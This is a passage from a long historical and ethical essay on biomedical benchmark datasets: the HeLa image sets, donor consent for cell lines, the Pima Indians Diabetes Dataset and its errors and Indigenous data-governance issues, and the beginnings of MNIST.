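By 2007 Murphy's group had cut the error from 17 per cent to 8.5 per cent by combining the votes of several classifiers. That year *A multiresolution approach to automated classification of protein subcellular location images* reported 95.26 per cent accuracy, or about 41 errors in 862 images. *Random subwindows and extremely randomized trees for image classification in cell biology* tested a general method not designed for cells, which misclassified 16.63 per cent of the images. It also noted that Murphy's group had tuned several settings on 2D HeLa itself. The dataset has no official test set, so researchers usually divide the images into ten parts, test on each part after training on the other nine, and average the results. Reporting the best of many settings tested this way tends to overstate its accuracy, and with so few images, chance alone can move a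 score by about a percentage point.

The description of the data changed as other people passed it on. A download script that the programmer icaoberg posted on GitHub reproduces the original licence, under which the images "remain the property of the Murphy Lab". Users could use the images only for non-commercial research, and had to cite the laboratory's papers, send Murphy a copy of any paper of their own, and include the notice when they shared the images. Shamir, Orlov and colleagues, in *IICBU 2008*, then put 2D HeLa into a suite of biological benchmarks that anyone could download with "no registration or license agreement". Their version has 860 images, and they list general-purpose dyes for the mitochondria and the endoplasmic reticulum, whereas earlier accounts list labelled proteins. Their own program scored between 80 and 85 per cent.

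In 2022 *Cell Phenotype Classification Based on Joint of Texture Information* described the 862 images as "10 classes of cell types", but all ten show the same type of cell, from the same woman.

In October 2026, Ruan and colleagues merged 2D HeLa with many other collections into MicroPool-2M, a dataset with about 2.5 million training images. The dataset also includes HeLa images from the Cell Tracking Challenge and other sources. The team used it to train a model to match pictures with written descriptions. Such a model can search a picture collection for, say, lysosomes in a given cell line.

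### HeLa cells on film and under the electron microscope

The Cell Tracking Challenge, which began in 2013, scores programs that follow living cells through time-lapse videos. In *The Cell Tracking Challenge*, Maška, Ulman and colleagues (2023) count 20 datasets, two of which show HeLa cells, and 50 teams from 19 countries.

One competition uses two sets of HeLa cell videos. A laboratory in Rotterdam filmed the first without stain, taking a picture every ten minutes for about 19 hours. The cells crowd together and are about as bright as the background, so their edges are hard to find. The second set came from Mitocheck, a European project on cell division. Its cells make a fluorescent protein that lights up the nucleus, and each competition video lasts about 45 hours and contains about 400 cell tracks.

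A program has to outline each cell and link it to itself in the next frame, and to its daughters if it divides. For outlines, the organisers compare the program's region S with the experts' region R:

J = |R ∩ S| / |R ∪ S|

If the program's region and the experts' region each cover 1,000 pixels and share 900, J is 900/1,100, or 0.82. A cell scores zero if the program finds no more than half of it. The tracking score depends on the corrections needed to turn the program's family tree of cells into the experts' tree. It is 1 if none are needed and 0 if they would take as much work as drawing the tree from scratch. Three experts mark the cells, and the majority view becomes the reference. The challenge's organizers keep the answers for its test videos secret, unlike those for 2D HeLa.

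The Rotterdam videos helped to establish U-Net, a neural network for outlining objects that became standard in medical imaging. In 2015 its developers at the University of Freiburg reported an average J of 77.5 per cent on the videos, compared with 46 per cent for the next best entry. Maška and colleagues no longer list either HeLa dataset among those where outlining most needs improvement. According to *TransientTrack* (2025), the best tracking scores across the challenge's datasets range from 0.802 to 0.994. Researchers still use the HeLa videos. *MicroscopyMatching* (2026), for example, uses the first video of each pair for training and the second for evaluation.

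The Francis Crick Institute in London supplied images at much higher magnification. Its microscopists set HeLa cells in resin, shaved off one very thin slice after another, and photographed each new surface with an electron microscope. Cefa Karabağ and colleagues at City, University of London, worked with them to label every pixel in 300 slices of a single cell, each 2,000 pixels square. The data are public as *HeLa cell images with four labels* (2020), and the labels are nuclear envelope, nucleus, rest of the cell and background. In the group's comparison, a hand-written sequence of image-processing steps labelled 99 per cent of pixels correctly, with a J of 93 per cent. U-Net, trained from scratch, labelled 92 per cent correctly but scored a J of only 56 per cent. Accuracy can be high even when a program outlines the nucleus badly, because most pixels are easy to label.

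### Who names Henrietta Lacks

Maška and colleagues name Henrietta Lacks in the list of abbreviations under a figure, where "HeLa" stands for "Henrietta Lacks human uterine cervical carcinoma immortalized cells". The entry comes between a human cancer line and mouse stem cells. They do not mention there how doctors got the cells.

Most descriptions of the image datasets introduce HeLa as a useful cell line. De, Urbanski and colleagues, who published pictures of HeLa nuclei and cell bodies, call it "a widely used immortalised cell line" and give its catalogue number. Stanford's *Cell cycle dataset* describes it as "a common cancer cell line". The Murphy Lab's licence names three papers to cite and the professor to notify, but not the donor. The Papers with Code description of *2D Hela* lists ten organelles and their stains but does not mention Lacks, and neither do Shamir and colleagues.

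The basic captions in MicroPool-2M give a structure and a cell line. Ruan and colleagues also had a language model write a sentence about each cell line, with instructions to cover its organ, species, cell type and biological properties. The instructions do not mention the person the cells came from. The ethics statement correctly notes that the researchers collected no new data on human subjects and no personally identifiable information.

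Makers of HeLa image datasets do not have to acknowledge Lacks or her family, but scientists who use the HeLa genome under the 2013 agreement must do so in their publications. The standard wording states that doctors took the cells without her knowledge or consent.

### Other cell lines behind biological benchmarks

Lacks is unusual among donors because her name is public. For most donors, leaving out the name protects them and their relatives, so it is more useful to ask what anyone recorded about permission than who the donors were.

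| Cell line | Use in benchmarks | Donor | What is documented about consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| U2OS | Images of protein locations and drug effects | A 15-year-old girl with bone cancer | Standard descriptions do not mention it |
| Hep G2 | Images of drug effects | A 15-year-old boy from Argentina with liver cancer | Standard descriptions do not mention it |
| K562 | Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off | A 53-year-old woman with leukaemia | Standard descriptions do not mention it |
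| HEK293 | Outlining nuclei | A fetus aborted in the Netherlands around 1970 | Much of the record is lost |
| H1 | Virtual Cell Challenge, 2025 | An embryo left over from fertility treatment | The donors consented and a review board approved |

*Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025) lists a set of about 1.9 million images of U2OS and Hep G2 cells, covering 2,464 compounds. The Human Protein Atlas, a Swedish project that maps proteins, has photographed 37 cell lines. *SubCell*, which describes a model trained on those pictures, gives the age, sex and tissue of several donors. One line came from a four-year-old girl with a nerve-cell cancer. Neither she nor the 15-year-old whose cells became U2OS could ordinarily have consented alone, and the descriptions do not mention their parents.

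Such records can disappear, as they did for HEK293. Alex van der Eb, whose Leiden laboratory prepared the original kidney cells, told an American advisory committee in 2001 that he had probably once known the reasons for the abortion, but that the information had been lost.

H1, an embryonic stem cell line, is the best documented of the lines and also among the newest in machine learning. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held its first Virtual Cell Challenge, in which entrants had to predict how switching off particular genes in H1 cells would change the activity of all the others. James Thomson's group in Wisconsin had announced H1 in 1998 and reported that the embryo donors had given informed consent. The donors agreed to stem cell research, but nobody could have told them about a prediction contest 27 years later. Their consent therefore works much like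 broad consent, although it is far more than most donors of the other lines are known to have given.

### Taking cells and taking data

Denton and colleagues compare datasets to HeLa cells in one sentence, writing that both reflect the power relationship between scientist and patient. They do not claim that copying a record is the same as cutting tissue.

The clearest similarity between HeLa cells and public datasets is that people can reuse both without asking permission. Nobody asked Lacks for permission in 1951, and by the 1990s Boland and Murphy did not have to ask anyone, because the Common Rule protects only living people and the cells were a standard laboratory supply. Each person who reuses the cells or a dataset can follow the rules without the person they came from ever hearing of it.

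The comparison also applies to control, since the Murphy Lab could set conditions on its pictures and ask for a copy of every paper, while the Lacks family had no say over either the cells or the pictures. The laboratory had a fair claim to something, because its members had stained, photographed and cropped hundreds of cells. The court in John Moore's case reasoned similarly about his cell line, but both arguments count the researchers' work and leave out the donor's contribution.

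Copying a photograph or a medical record leaves the original where it was. A surgeon who takes tissue removes something, and Lacks's estate alleges that the removal injured her. This difference makes "theft" a poor word for most data collection. It matters less for what came after 1951, because HeLa cells in a laboratory in Rotterdam did not deprive the Lacks family of anything physical either. The family objected that others used the cells, profited from them and published private facts without asking, and all of that can happen with copied data.

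How much the material reveals matters more. Nobody can learn from a picture of a HeLa cell what Lacks looked like or which diseases run in her family. At most, a program can recognise the cell line, which is already on the bottle's label. Ruan and colleagues' model identified both the structure and the cell line in 98.46 per cent of new pictures showing combinations it had trained on. That fell to 36.53 per cent on pictures from an outside collection, so the model may partly have learned how particular laboratories take photographs. GPT-6, a general-purpose model, got 12 of 30 right when choosing from ten answers.

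A stranger can match a face to a name, and a genome describes a person's relatives as well as the person. Judged by what they reveal about people, some datasets are more intrusive than a tube of cells, and the HeLa image sets are among the least intrusive collections in machine learning.

### Whether the origin matters to the science

Many scientists would say that how the HeLa cells were obtained doesn't affect the results. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the general point in 1938, when he distinguished how people arrive at a claim from the grounds for believing it. Boland and Murphy's network would still have labelled 83 per cent of the cells correctly if Lacks had consented, and the donor's identity doesn't change which program is more accurate.

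This argument is right about the score, but it does not show that taking the cells was acceptable, because a result can be true even if it was obtained wrongly. It also depends on researchers knowing what their material is, which they often learn only by tracing where it came from.

The 2022 paper that wrongly describes the ten classes as cell types also reports tests of its method on 63,445 pictures of HEp-2 cells, from a contest at a computer vision conference. To diagnose autoimmune disease, doctors put a patient's blood serum on HEp-2 cells and look at which parts the antibodies stick to. In the 1950s, the line's makers believed they had grown it from a cancer of the larynx, but later genetic tests showed that it was HeLa, which had overrun the original culture. The cells in both datasets therefore descend from Lacks's tumour, so good scores on both are not evidence that a method works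 on cells from different people.

Records can be inconsistent in smaller ways too. The Cell Tracking Challenge described the H157 cells in one of its datasets as lung cancer in 2017 and as mouth cancer in 2023. The difference could matter to anyone judging how far a program's results carry over to other tissues, since they often don't. Ruan and colleagues' model was right 34.07 per cent of the time on cell lines missing from its training data.

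Dataset makers can accept that the cells' origin matters and still keep the images. Lacks's relatives chose controlled access to her genome over withholding it from researchers entirely. For images that reveal so little, dataset makers could simply add the acknowledgement that genome researchers already use, which would not change any benchmark scores.

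## The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, 1965 to the present

The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset is a table of medical measurements from 768 women in southern Arizona. Researchers and students have tested machine learning methods on it since 1990, often for purposes unrelated to diabetes. The women's names are not in the data, but the title identifies their community. The fullest account of the dataset's origins is *Digital Natives* (2017), by Joanna Radin, a historian of medicine at Yale. It follows the data from examinations on a reservation to a public file on the internet.

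### The Gila River and the rise of diabetes

The people whom scientists called the Pima call themselves Akimel O'odham, or River People. By one account, the name "Pima" dates from the early 1600s, when Spanish settlers questioned them and mistook their answer, a phrase meaning "I don't know", for the name of the people.

The Pima's ancestors had dug canals up to 30 feet wide to carry water from the Gila River to their fields. The US government created the Gila River reservation, outside what is now Phoenix, in 1859. During the 1870s and 1880s, non-Native farmers upstream built dams and diversions that cut off the water. In 1902 the anthropologist Frank Russell, who was collecting objects on the reservation, told his employer that because the people were starving, he was getting things he could not otherwise have obtained.

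At about that time another anthropologist, Aleš Hrdlička, reported a single case of diabetes there. He had no blood tests and may have missed others. Over the next forty years the community went through famine, and the federal government sent canned and processed food. By 1990 epidemiologists were reporting that the reservation had the highest recorded rate of type 2 diabetes of any geographically defined population.

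Members of the community blame their high rate of diabetes on the loss of their farms and the food that replaced their crops. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel suggested a hereditary cause, the "thrifty genotype". He thought that peoples who had lived through repeated famines might carry genes for storing energy efficiently, and that these genes would cause diabetes once food was always plentiful. Both explanations could be partly right, but genes cannot have changed fast enough to account for the rise by themselves. In 2006 Leslie Schulz and colleagues reported that 6.9 per cent of Pima people in a Mexican mountain village had type 2 diabetes, compared with 38 per cent of those in Arizona. Critics have suggested that researchers' emphasis on genes led some people on the reservation to see diabetes as part of being Pima and not as something they could prevent.

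### The federal study

In 1963 researchers from the NIH surveyed the reservation for rheumatoid arthritis and were surprised to find so much diabetes. Two years later the NIH institute now called the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK) began a long-term study with the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that ran the local hospital. The study was observational, so its staff recorded who became ill but did not test treatments. They planned to run it for ten years but continued for more than forty.

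The staff asked every resident aged five or over to take part, and examined participants about every two years. In the main test, a participant drank a sugar solution and gave blood two hours later. A glucose level of 200 milligrams per decilitre or more counted as diabetes. By 1996, according to Clifton Bogardus, one of the project's leaders, its scientists had examined well over 90 per cent of the people on the reservation at least once.

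Radin argues that the reservation's legal boundary made the research possible by enclosing a population that scientists could treat as a natural laboratory. Neel, who visited as a consultant in 1965, wrote that some questions about Indian health were easier to study on the reservation than in Phoenix or Tucson.

When the study began, no federal regulation required consent for research of this kind. Radin does not describe what participants signed or what the staff told them about sharing their records. She reports that in the 1990s participants continued to get medical care and also received $50, free transport and a meal for each round of tests.

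Radin thinks this undervalues what they did. She draws on Melinda Cooper and Catherine Waldby, who regard taking part in medical research as labour and argue that calling participants "volunteers" helps keep their pay low. Ethics boards, however, limit payments because a large sum could push a poor person into accepting risks she would otherwise refuse. That concern is weaker for a blood test than for an experimental drug, and it does not justify excluding participants from decisions about the data.

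Community members also asked what they were getting from the research. In 1996, after three decades of observation, the NIH paid for its first large prevention programme on the reservation. The same year it published a pamphlet, *The Pima Indians: Pathfinders for Health*, which described participants as "giving a great gift to the world". Radin suspects the pamphlet was partly meant to calm people who felt researchers had used them as guinea pigs. At the turn of the century, rates of obesity and diabetes on the reservation had not noticeably fallen.

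### How 768 examinations became a test

In 1988 Jack Smith and four colleagues, from the NIH and Johns Hopkins University, used the study's records to test whether a program that learned from examples could forecast which women would develop diabetes within five years. One of the colleagues, William Knowler, had worked on the reservation study since 1975.

The researchers used one examination from each woman, taken when she was at least 21 and did not have diabetes. They marked it 1 if doctors diagnosed diabetes within the next five years, and 0 if a test at least five years later found none. They excluded examinations less than a year before a diagnosis because those cases were too easy to forecast. This left 768 examinations, 268 of them marked 1.

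Each row of the table gives eight numbers: how often the woman had been pregnant, her blood glucose two hours after the sugar drink, her diastolic blood pressure, the thickness of a fold of skin on her upper arm, her insulin level, her body mass index, her age, and a score for diabetes in her family. The team invented that score, the diabetes pedigree function, for this study:

DPF = (Σᵢ Kᵢ(88 − Aᵢ) + 20) / (Σⱼ Kⱼ(Bⱼ − 14) + 50)

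The top sum covers relatives who already had diabetes, and Aᵢ is the age at which doctors diagnosed relative i. The bottom sum covers relatives who did not have it, and Bⱼ is relative j's age at the last examination that found no diabetes. K is the share of genes in common: 0.5 for a parent or full sister, 0.25 for a grandparent or aunt, and 0.125 for a first cousin. The formula uses the constants 14 and 88 because nearly all the relatives' diagnoses had come between those ages.

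Suppose a woman's mother developed diabetes at 40 and her father did not have it at 54. The numerator is 0.5 × 48 + 20 = 44 and the denominator is 0.5 × 40 + 50 = 70, so her score is 0.63. If her father had instead been diagnosed at 54, her score would be 61/50, or 1.22. A woman with no relatives in the records gets 20/50, or 0.40, slightly below the average.

The team could calculate this score only because the study had also examined most of the women's relatives, so each row contains a little information about people who are not in the table. Radin also objects to the idea of family behind the score. It counts only shared genes, whereas Akimel O'odham kinship extends across the community and to animals and places.

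The program, ADAP, was an early kind of neural network. Shvartser, a student who wrote a tutorial on the dataset, describes its three layers. The first divides the range of each variable into intervals and switches on a sensor for the interval that contains the woman's value. Each unit in the middle layer responds when enough of the sensors connected to it are on. The last layer adds up the weighted responses to produce a forecast between 0 and 1. When a forecast is wrong, the program adjusts the weights.

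Smith's team trained ADAP on 576 cases and tested it on the other 192. According to the file's documentation, *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990), they counted any forecast above 0.448 as a prediction of diabetes. At that cutoff, ADAP correctly identified 76 per cent of the women who developed diabetes (its sensitivity) and 76 per cent of those who did not (its specificity). Predicting "no" for every woman in the full dataset would be right 65 per cent of the time but would miss everyone who developed diabetes.

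None of the women had diabetes at the examination recorded in the table, and no glucose value in it is above 199. A program trained on these rows therefore learns to forecast diabetes rather than detect it. But the documentation describes the outcome as whether the patient "shows signs of diabetes", and many later users have taken the dataset for a collection of diabetic and healthy women. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), for example, describes the outcome as showing whether the person is diabetic.

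A program trained on the Pima data may also forecast badly for other populations. Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, point out that researchers often ignore how common diabetes is among the Pima. If 35 per cent of women will develop the disease, as in this dataset, a program with ADAP's sensitivity and specificity is correct for about 63 per cent of the women it flags. In a population where 10 per cent will, it is correct for only about 26 per cent, because most of its warnings go to the much larger group who will stay well.

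### Zeros that stand for missing values

In the dataset, 35 of the women have a blood pressure of zero and 11 have a body mass index of zero, which are impossible values. Whoever prepared the file had entered 0 where a measurement was missing. The documentation nevertheless lists the number of missing values as "None", and the repository that published the file normally marked missing values with a question mark, so a user had some reason to think that the zeros were real.

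The zeros greatly lower the average insulin value. Only 394 of the 768 women have a measured value, and those values average 155.5. The documentation gives 79.8, which is the sum of the measured values, about 61,290, divided by all 768.

| Variable | Zeros | Average counting zeros | Average of real measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin (μU/ml) | 374 | 79.8 | 155.5 |
| Skin fold (mm) | 227 | 20.5 | 29.2 |
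| Blood pressure (mm Hg) | 35 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| Body mass index | 11 | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| Glucose (mg/dl) | 5 | 120.9 | 121.7 |

*Cost-Sensitive Classification* (1995) repeated that the dataset had no missing values. Statisticians caught the problem at about the same time, and the R Project, which maintains a programming language for statistics, now distributes a version that marks the five columns' zeros as missing. Later papers still made mistakes. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) reported that keeping only the rows with nonzero values left 768 rows, which is the whole table. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) treated the zeros as missing when training its program, but gave the average skin fold as 20.5 millimetres, a figure that includes the zeros.

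Users who notice the zeros deal with them in different ways. *Copula Adapted Directed Acyclic Graph for Cluster Representation of Biomedical Data* (2026) drops every woman with an impossible zero in any of four columns, which leaves 393. R Documentation's *Pima.tr* describes another version, which leaves out the insulin column and keeps 532 women. Other users replace the zeros with an average. In the sample rows on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pima*, five of the eight women have an insulin level of exactly 155, almost certainly because someone replaced the zeros with the mean.

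As a result, two papers can report scores on "the Pima dataset" that are based on different people. The usual file also does not mark which 192 women were in the original test set, so researchers make their own splits. *Federated Learning Architecture* uses a 90 to 10 split, which leaves about 77 women for testing. With so few, a score of 76 per cent would typically vary by about five points by chance.

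Filling gaps can also reveal the outcome to the program, as when a researcher replaces missing insulin values with one number for women who developed diabetes and another for those who did not. An unusually high score is a reason to check for this. Yildirim (2022), in *Pima-Indians-Diabetes-Dataset*, reports 92.86 per cent accuracy on an altered copy of the data, far above ADAP's, but does not explain in the summary how he treated the zeros.

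### How the file reached Irvine

David Aha started the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1987, while he was a doctoral student at Irvine. He had heard people at conferences call for such a collection, but nobody had made one. He asked for the datasets he had read about in publications, and recalled announcing the archive once he had about 25. Two fellow students, Jeff Schlimmer and Doug Fisher, helped him.

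Aha (1990) listed 48 databases on 3 March 1990. Anyone with access to the network could copy them by logging in with "anonymous" as both user name and password. People without a good connection received them on magnetic tape by post. In a *Summary and List of Correspondents*, Aha wrote that the purpose was to collect databases that researchers had already written about, so that others could compare their programs with published results. He counted correspondents in 11 countries.

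Aha did restrict some medical data. Ivan Bratko, a Slovenian computer scientist, had donated records of cancer patients in Ljubljana on condition that only academic institutions could have them. When Terence Fogarty of Bristol Polytechnic asked for the breast cancer file in January 1990, Aha noted in his *List of Transactions* that he was holding it back until Fogarty confirmed that he worked at an academic institution. Other donors of medical data required accurate citation. Donors could set conditions, and Aha enforced them, but the patients had no part in deciding them.

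The Pima file came from Vincent Sigillito of the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, a research centre that works mainly for the military. Merz, Murphy and Aha, in *Receiving Dates for New Databases and Domain Theories*, record that it arrived on 9 May 1990 with two other datasets from him, one of which contained radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. Access to the Pima file was unrestricted. Radin does not report whether anyone at the NIH or in the tribal government approved its publication.

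The donation probably came before Sigillito sponsored Aha's postdoctoral post at Johns Hopkins in the early 1990s, though Radin cites that sponsorship to explain it. In *Access Information for Learning-Related Repositories*, Aha (1990) still signed himself as Irvine's librarian on 15 August, three months after the file arrived. The two men may well have been in touch by then.

### From diabetes to manhole covers

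Aha told Radin that the dataset was popular because it was about something important, was small enough to work with, and came as a table that suited the programs of the time. Even the missing values appealed to some users, because real data are seldom complete. The dataset's page had about 90,000 views in 2015 and nearly 260,000 by March 2017.

Radin came across the dataset while talking to a mathematician who was helping the power company Con Edison predict fires under the streets of New York, which can blow the covers off manholes. To develop her algorithms, the mathematician needed complex data that other people had already checked, and one of the datasets she used was Pima. Its medical records contain nothing about electric cables, but if a method classifies the records in several unrelated datasets well, its designer has some reason to trust it on a new problem. Pima was one of the standard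 datasets for these tests.

The dataset has since served many other purposes. *Distinguishing cause from effect* uses four pairs of its columns, such as age and blood pressure, to test programs that guess which of two things causes the other. Fabris and colleagues record that Chen and colleagues used it in work on fair clustering, with age as the characteristic that a fair program should not discriminate by. Paullada and colleagues, who brought Radin's history to the attention of machine learning researchers in 2020, present the dataset as an example of data moving from one context to another.

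Radin warns against treating the dataset as machine learning's equivalent of a fruit fly, a comparison that Denton and colleagues later made for benchmarks in general. She accepts that the comparison fits how researchers use the dataset, but objects that it leaves out the Akimel O'odham, who still live on the reservation and still get diabetes.

Some computer scientists disliked the repository. According to Aha, Lorenza Saitta complained at a 1995 workshop that it let people publish dull papers that made a small change to a known algorithm and reported a small improvement on the same old datasets. She and Filippo Neri developed the argument in a 1998 article, writing that designers of learning systems tended to think about themselves, the data and perhaps an expert, but almost never about the people who would use the result.

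The Pima table supports part of this complaint. On 192 test cases, an improvement of one percentage point means classifying about two more women correctly, which could easily be luck. But before shared datasets existed, researchers could report success on private data and nobody could check. Saitta and Neri wanted researchers to also work with users on real problems, which takes longer and makes results harder to compare. Radin notes that their argument resembles that of Indigenous scholars who want communities to help shape research, although Saitta and Neri were concerned with the users of programs, not the people in the data.

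### The community's rules for research

In 2009 the Gila River Indian Community adopted an ordinance on medical and health care research. Its council found that researchers had worked in ways that "do not respect the human dignity of human subjects" and had ignored the community's interest in preserving its culture. Anyone proposing a study must now tell a review board who will own the data and what control the participants and the community will have over current and future uses.

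If such a rule had existed in 1965, the question of whether to publish the data would have come up before anyone made a public file. The rule does not help much with existing copies, because a tribal government has little power over people outside the reservation who download the data. Federal rules do give tribal law some weight in new research. The 2018 version of the Common Rule leaves in force tribal laws that give participants additional protection.

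Radin asked for interviews while she was writing her history. The head of the community committee that controls research permission did not reply, although a colleague the committee trusted had recommended her. Non-Indigenous health workers with long ties to the reservation did not reply either. About ten years earlier, Rachel Winer, a Yale undergraduate, had interviewed people from both groups. Radin interprets the silence through the work of the anthropologist Audra Simpson, who argues that refusing to answer a researcher can be a political act. That is plausible after the ordinance, but people can leave a request unanswered for many reasons, and Radin says her account is partial.

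It is therefore hard to know what the community thinks about the benchmark. Radin quotes Richard Narcia, then the community's lieutenant governor, who told a Senate committee in 2000 that his people had lost "direct control" over the treatment of serious diseases affecting them. She connects this with the loss of control over data, but Narcia was talking about health care.

### The Havasupai case

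Radin writes that the ordinance was partly a response to researchers who had reused other tribes' tissue without consent. The best-known American case also took place in Arizona. The Havasupai, a tribe of several hundred people in the Grand Canyon, were worried about diabetes, and in 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began collecting blood samples from them, eventually from more than 200 members. The consent form mentioned research into the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", but many donors understood that the work was about diabetes.

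The researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient movement of peoples into the Americas. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account that it originated in the canyon. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of these studies in 2003 at a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe banned the university's researchers from its land and sued. A trial court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, and an appeals court reinstated it in 2008. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood.

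Therese Markow, the geneticist in charge, defended the work, arguing that progress on a disease often comes from studies that seem to have little to do with it. The wording of the form was broad enough to cover schizophrenia, but migration is much harder to fit under "medical disorders". Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the consent was valid.

Both the Pima and the Havasupai data came from people in Arizona who were helping with diabetes research, and researchers put both to other uses. The Havasupai knew which university had their blood and could get it back, but nobody could collect every copy of the Pima table. The Havasupai also objected to findings about themselves, whereas someone who tests an algorithm for predicting manhole fires on the Pima table usually reports nothing about the Akimel O'odham except the algorithm's accuracy on their data.

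### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that data about an Indigenous people should be subject to that people's laws. Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, contrast this with the usual practice of applying the law of the country that holds the data. First Nations in Canada, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia, and Māori in New Zealand have each written their own version of the principle. Brown and colleagues apply it to the collection, storage, reuse and destruction of data, not only to the signing of a form.

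In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote them to complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. FAIR does not require data to be open to everyone, but it covers how well data can circulate, not who decides how they are used. The Pima table is easy to find, open and often reused, but it does poorly on CARE.

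| CARE principle | What it asks | The Pima dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The people should gain from uses of their data | Radin records no benefit to the community from its use as a benchmark |
| Authority to control | The people should decide who may use the data and how | Staff at the NIH and Johns Hopkins and the repository's librarian made the decisions |
| Responsibility | Users should account for how their work supports the people | Users only have to credit the source |
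| Ethics | The people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage | The documentation does not mention consent |

The principles appeared in 2019, so nobody could have followed them in 1990. They are more useful as a guide to what people who hold copies of the dataset could do now, such as attaching a notice of the community's interest to the file. Brown and colleagues describe labels of this kind, which can stay attached to a dataset and state its origin and conditions of use.

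The principles have no legal force, and they leave open who should decide. The women took part as individuals, and one of them might be glad for anyone to use her data. A tribal government might refuse on behalf of everyone, or it might allow uses she would object to. Communities can require both individual and collective agreement, as the Gila River ordinance in effect does by adding the community's review to the participants' consent. The San people of southern Africa went further in a code they published in 2017. They do not give broad consent in advance, so researchers have to return and ask before using data for a new purpose.

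### What removing the names protects

Defenders of the dataset usually argue that it is de-identified. It has no names or addresses, and without examination dates a woman's age does not reveal when she was born. The Common Rule exempts research on such records, and Radin gives no example of anyone identifying a woman in the table. Because the study examined most of a small community, a neighbour might recognise an unusual combination of age and number of pregnancies, but the risk to any one woman seems low.

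De-identification doesn't protect the Pima as a group, because the dataset is named after them. The name also covers people who never took part, including members of the neighbouring Salt River Pima-Maricopa Indian Community. Generations of students have met the Pima only as an example of diabetes. Rogers and colleagues, three of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, warn that algorithms trained on data about American Indians could reinforce stereotypes about them, and urge developers to work with the communities.

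It is difficult to show how much harm the benchmark itself has done. Epidemiologists had already made the community famous for diabetes, and their research has helped doctors in many countries understand the disease. A student's practice exercise adds little to that fame or to those benefits. The stronger objection is about authority, since people agreed to be examined for a study of their own community's health, and others decided that the results could be used for anything. That objection holds even if no woman is ever identified and no one is harmed.

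Few users of the dataset discuss permission. An exception is *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021), in which researchers plan a project around the dataset and note that publishing results would "most likely, require consent by the Pima people". US regulations do not require such consent for a public file without names, but the paper's view of what researchers owe the community is close to the CARE principles.

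Dropping the community's name would reduce the stereotyping, and some copies, such as mldata's *datasets-UCI diabetes* (2010), already omit it. But a user of a table called "diabetes" has less reason to ask where it came from or to suspect that it is a poor guide to other populations. The community would also find the data harder to trace. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about universities, which cannot let Māori govern data that nobody knows the universities hold.

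### Where the data are now

The Irvine repository no longer offers the Pima dataset, though it still distributes many others, including Adult, the census extract that dominates fairness research. The Pima page was still receiving views in March 2017, and Fabris and colleagues listed the dataset as unavailable in 2022. People kept using it after its removal, as often happens when copies are already in circulation.

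Kaggle, a data competition site, has hosted a copy since 2016. OpenML, a platform for sharing machine learning experiments, hosts another as dataset 37 and keeps the original claim that no values are missing. The R versions come with widely used packages. The software library TorchUncertainty downloads the table from OpenML automatically, so a programmer can use it without visiting any page that describes it.

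Researchers were still using the Pima dataset in 2026. *A Unified Three-Stage Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Detection* (2026) cites the Irvine repository as the source of the data, years after the repository removed the file. *Federated Learning Architecture* describes a system for training models on medical records without moving the records out of the institutions that hold them, and tests it on the Pima dataset.

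Yildirim's copy of the dataset is labelled CC0, which gives up all copyright, while TorchUncertainty's programmers advise users to check each dataset's licence. A licence for this dataset would settle very little about permission, because copyright does not cover bare measurements and none of the people who uploaded copies could give permission on behalf of the women or the Gila River Indian Community.

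## MNIST and the people who wrote its digits

Like the Pima table, MNIST grew out of a US government project, but the people in it knew that their writing was being collected to test computers. Employees of the Census Bureau and high school students in Maryland filled in forms with digits and letters around 1990. For more than twenty years, researchers tested programs on these digits but could not tell who had written each one.

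### Why the Census Bureau wanted machines to read

As the US population grew, census officials turned to punched-card machines in the late 1800s, and in the 1950s to computers and a scanner that detected marks on microfilmed forms. People still had to type in the handwritten answers. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that the Census Bureau had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting, and had found most of the claims premature when it checked them.

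In the late 1980s the bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help it test such claims. NIST had already prepared shared speech data for DARPA, and it later distributed collections of face photographs. The bureau mainly wanted to save labour. Route Fifty's *Advanced OCR system will capture Census 2000* (1998) reports that the bureau eventually hired Lockheed Martin, for $49 million, to build a system that would process about 130 million forms in 100 days and reduce the number of temporary typists.

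### Two groups of writers

NIST designed a one-page form with boxes to fill in. The form had 130 digits, thirteen of each, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2026). Writers also copied the alphabet in capital and small letters, and the 52-word preamble to the US Constitution.

Of the bureau's 3,400 permanent field workers, 2,100 returned the form as part of the 1990 census programme. NIST later collected forms for a test set from 500 mathematics and science students at a high school in Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters. The students filled in the forms during class.

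*Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) describes how every character was then labelled. A program cut the employees' forms into single characters and gave each one a provisional label based on the order of the boxes. It cut 11.2 per cent of the characters wrongly, which also made some of the labels wrong, so one laboratory worker checked more than 300,000 images one by one. This took about six months, at roughly 2,400 images per working day.

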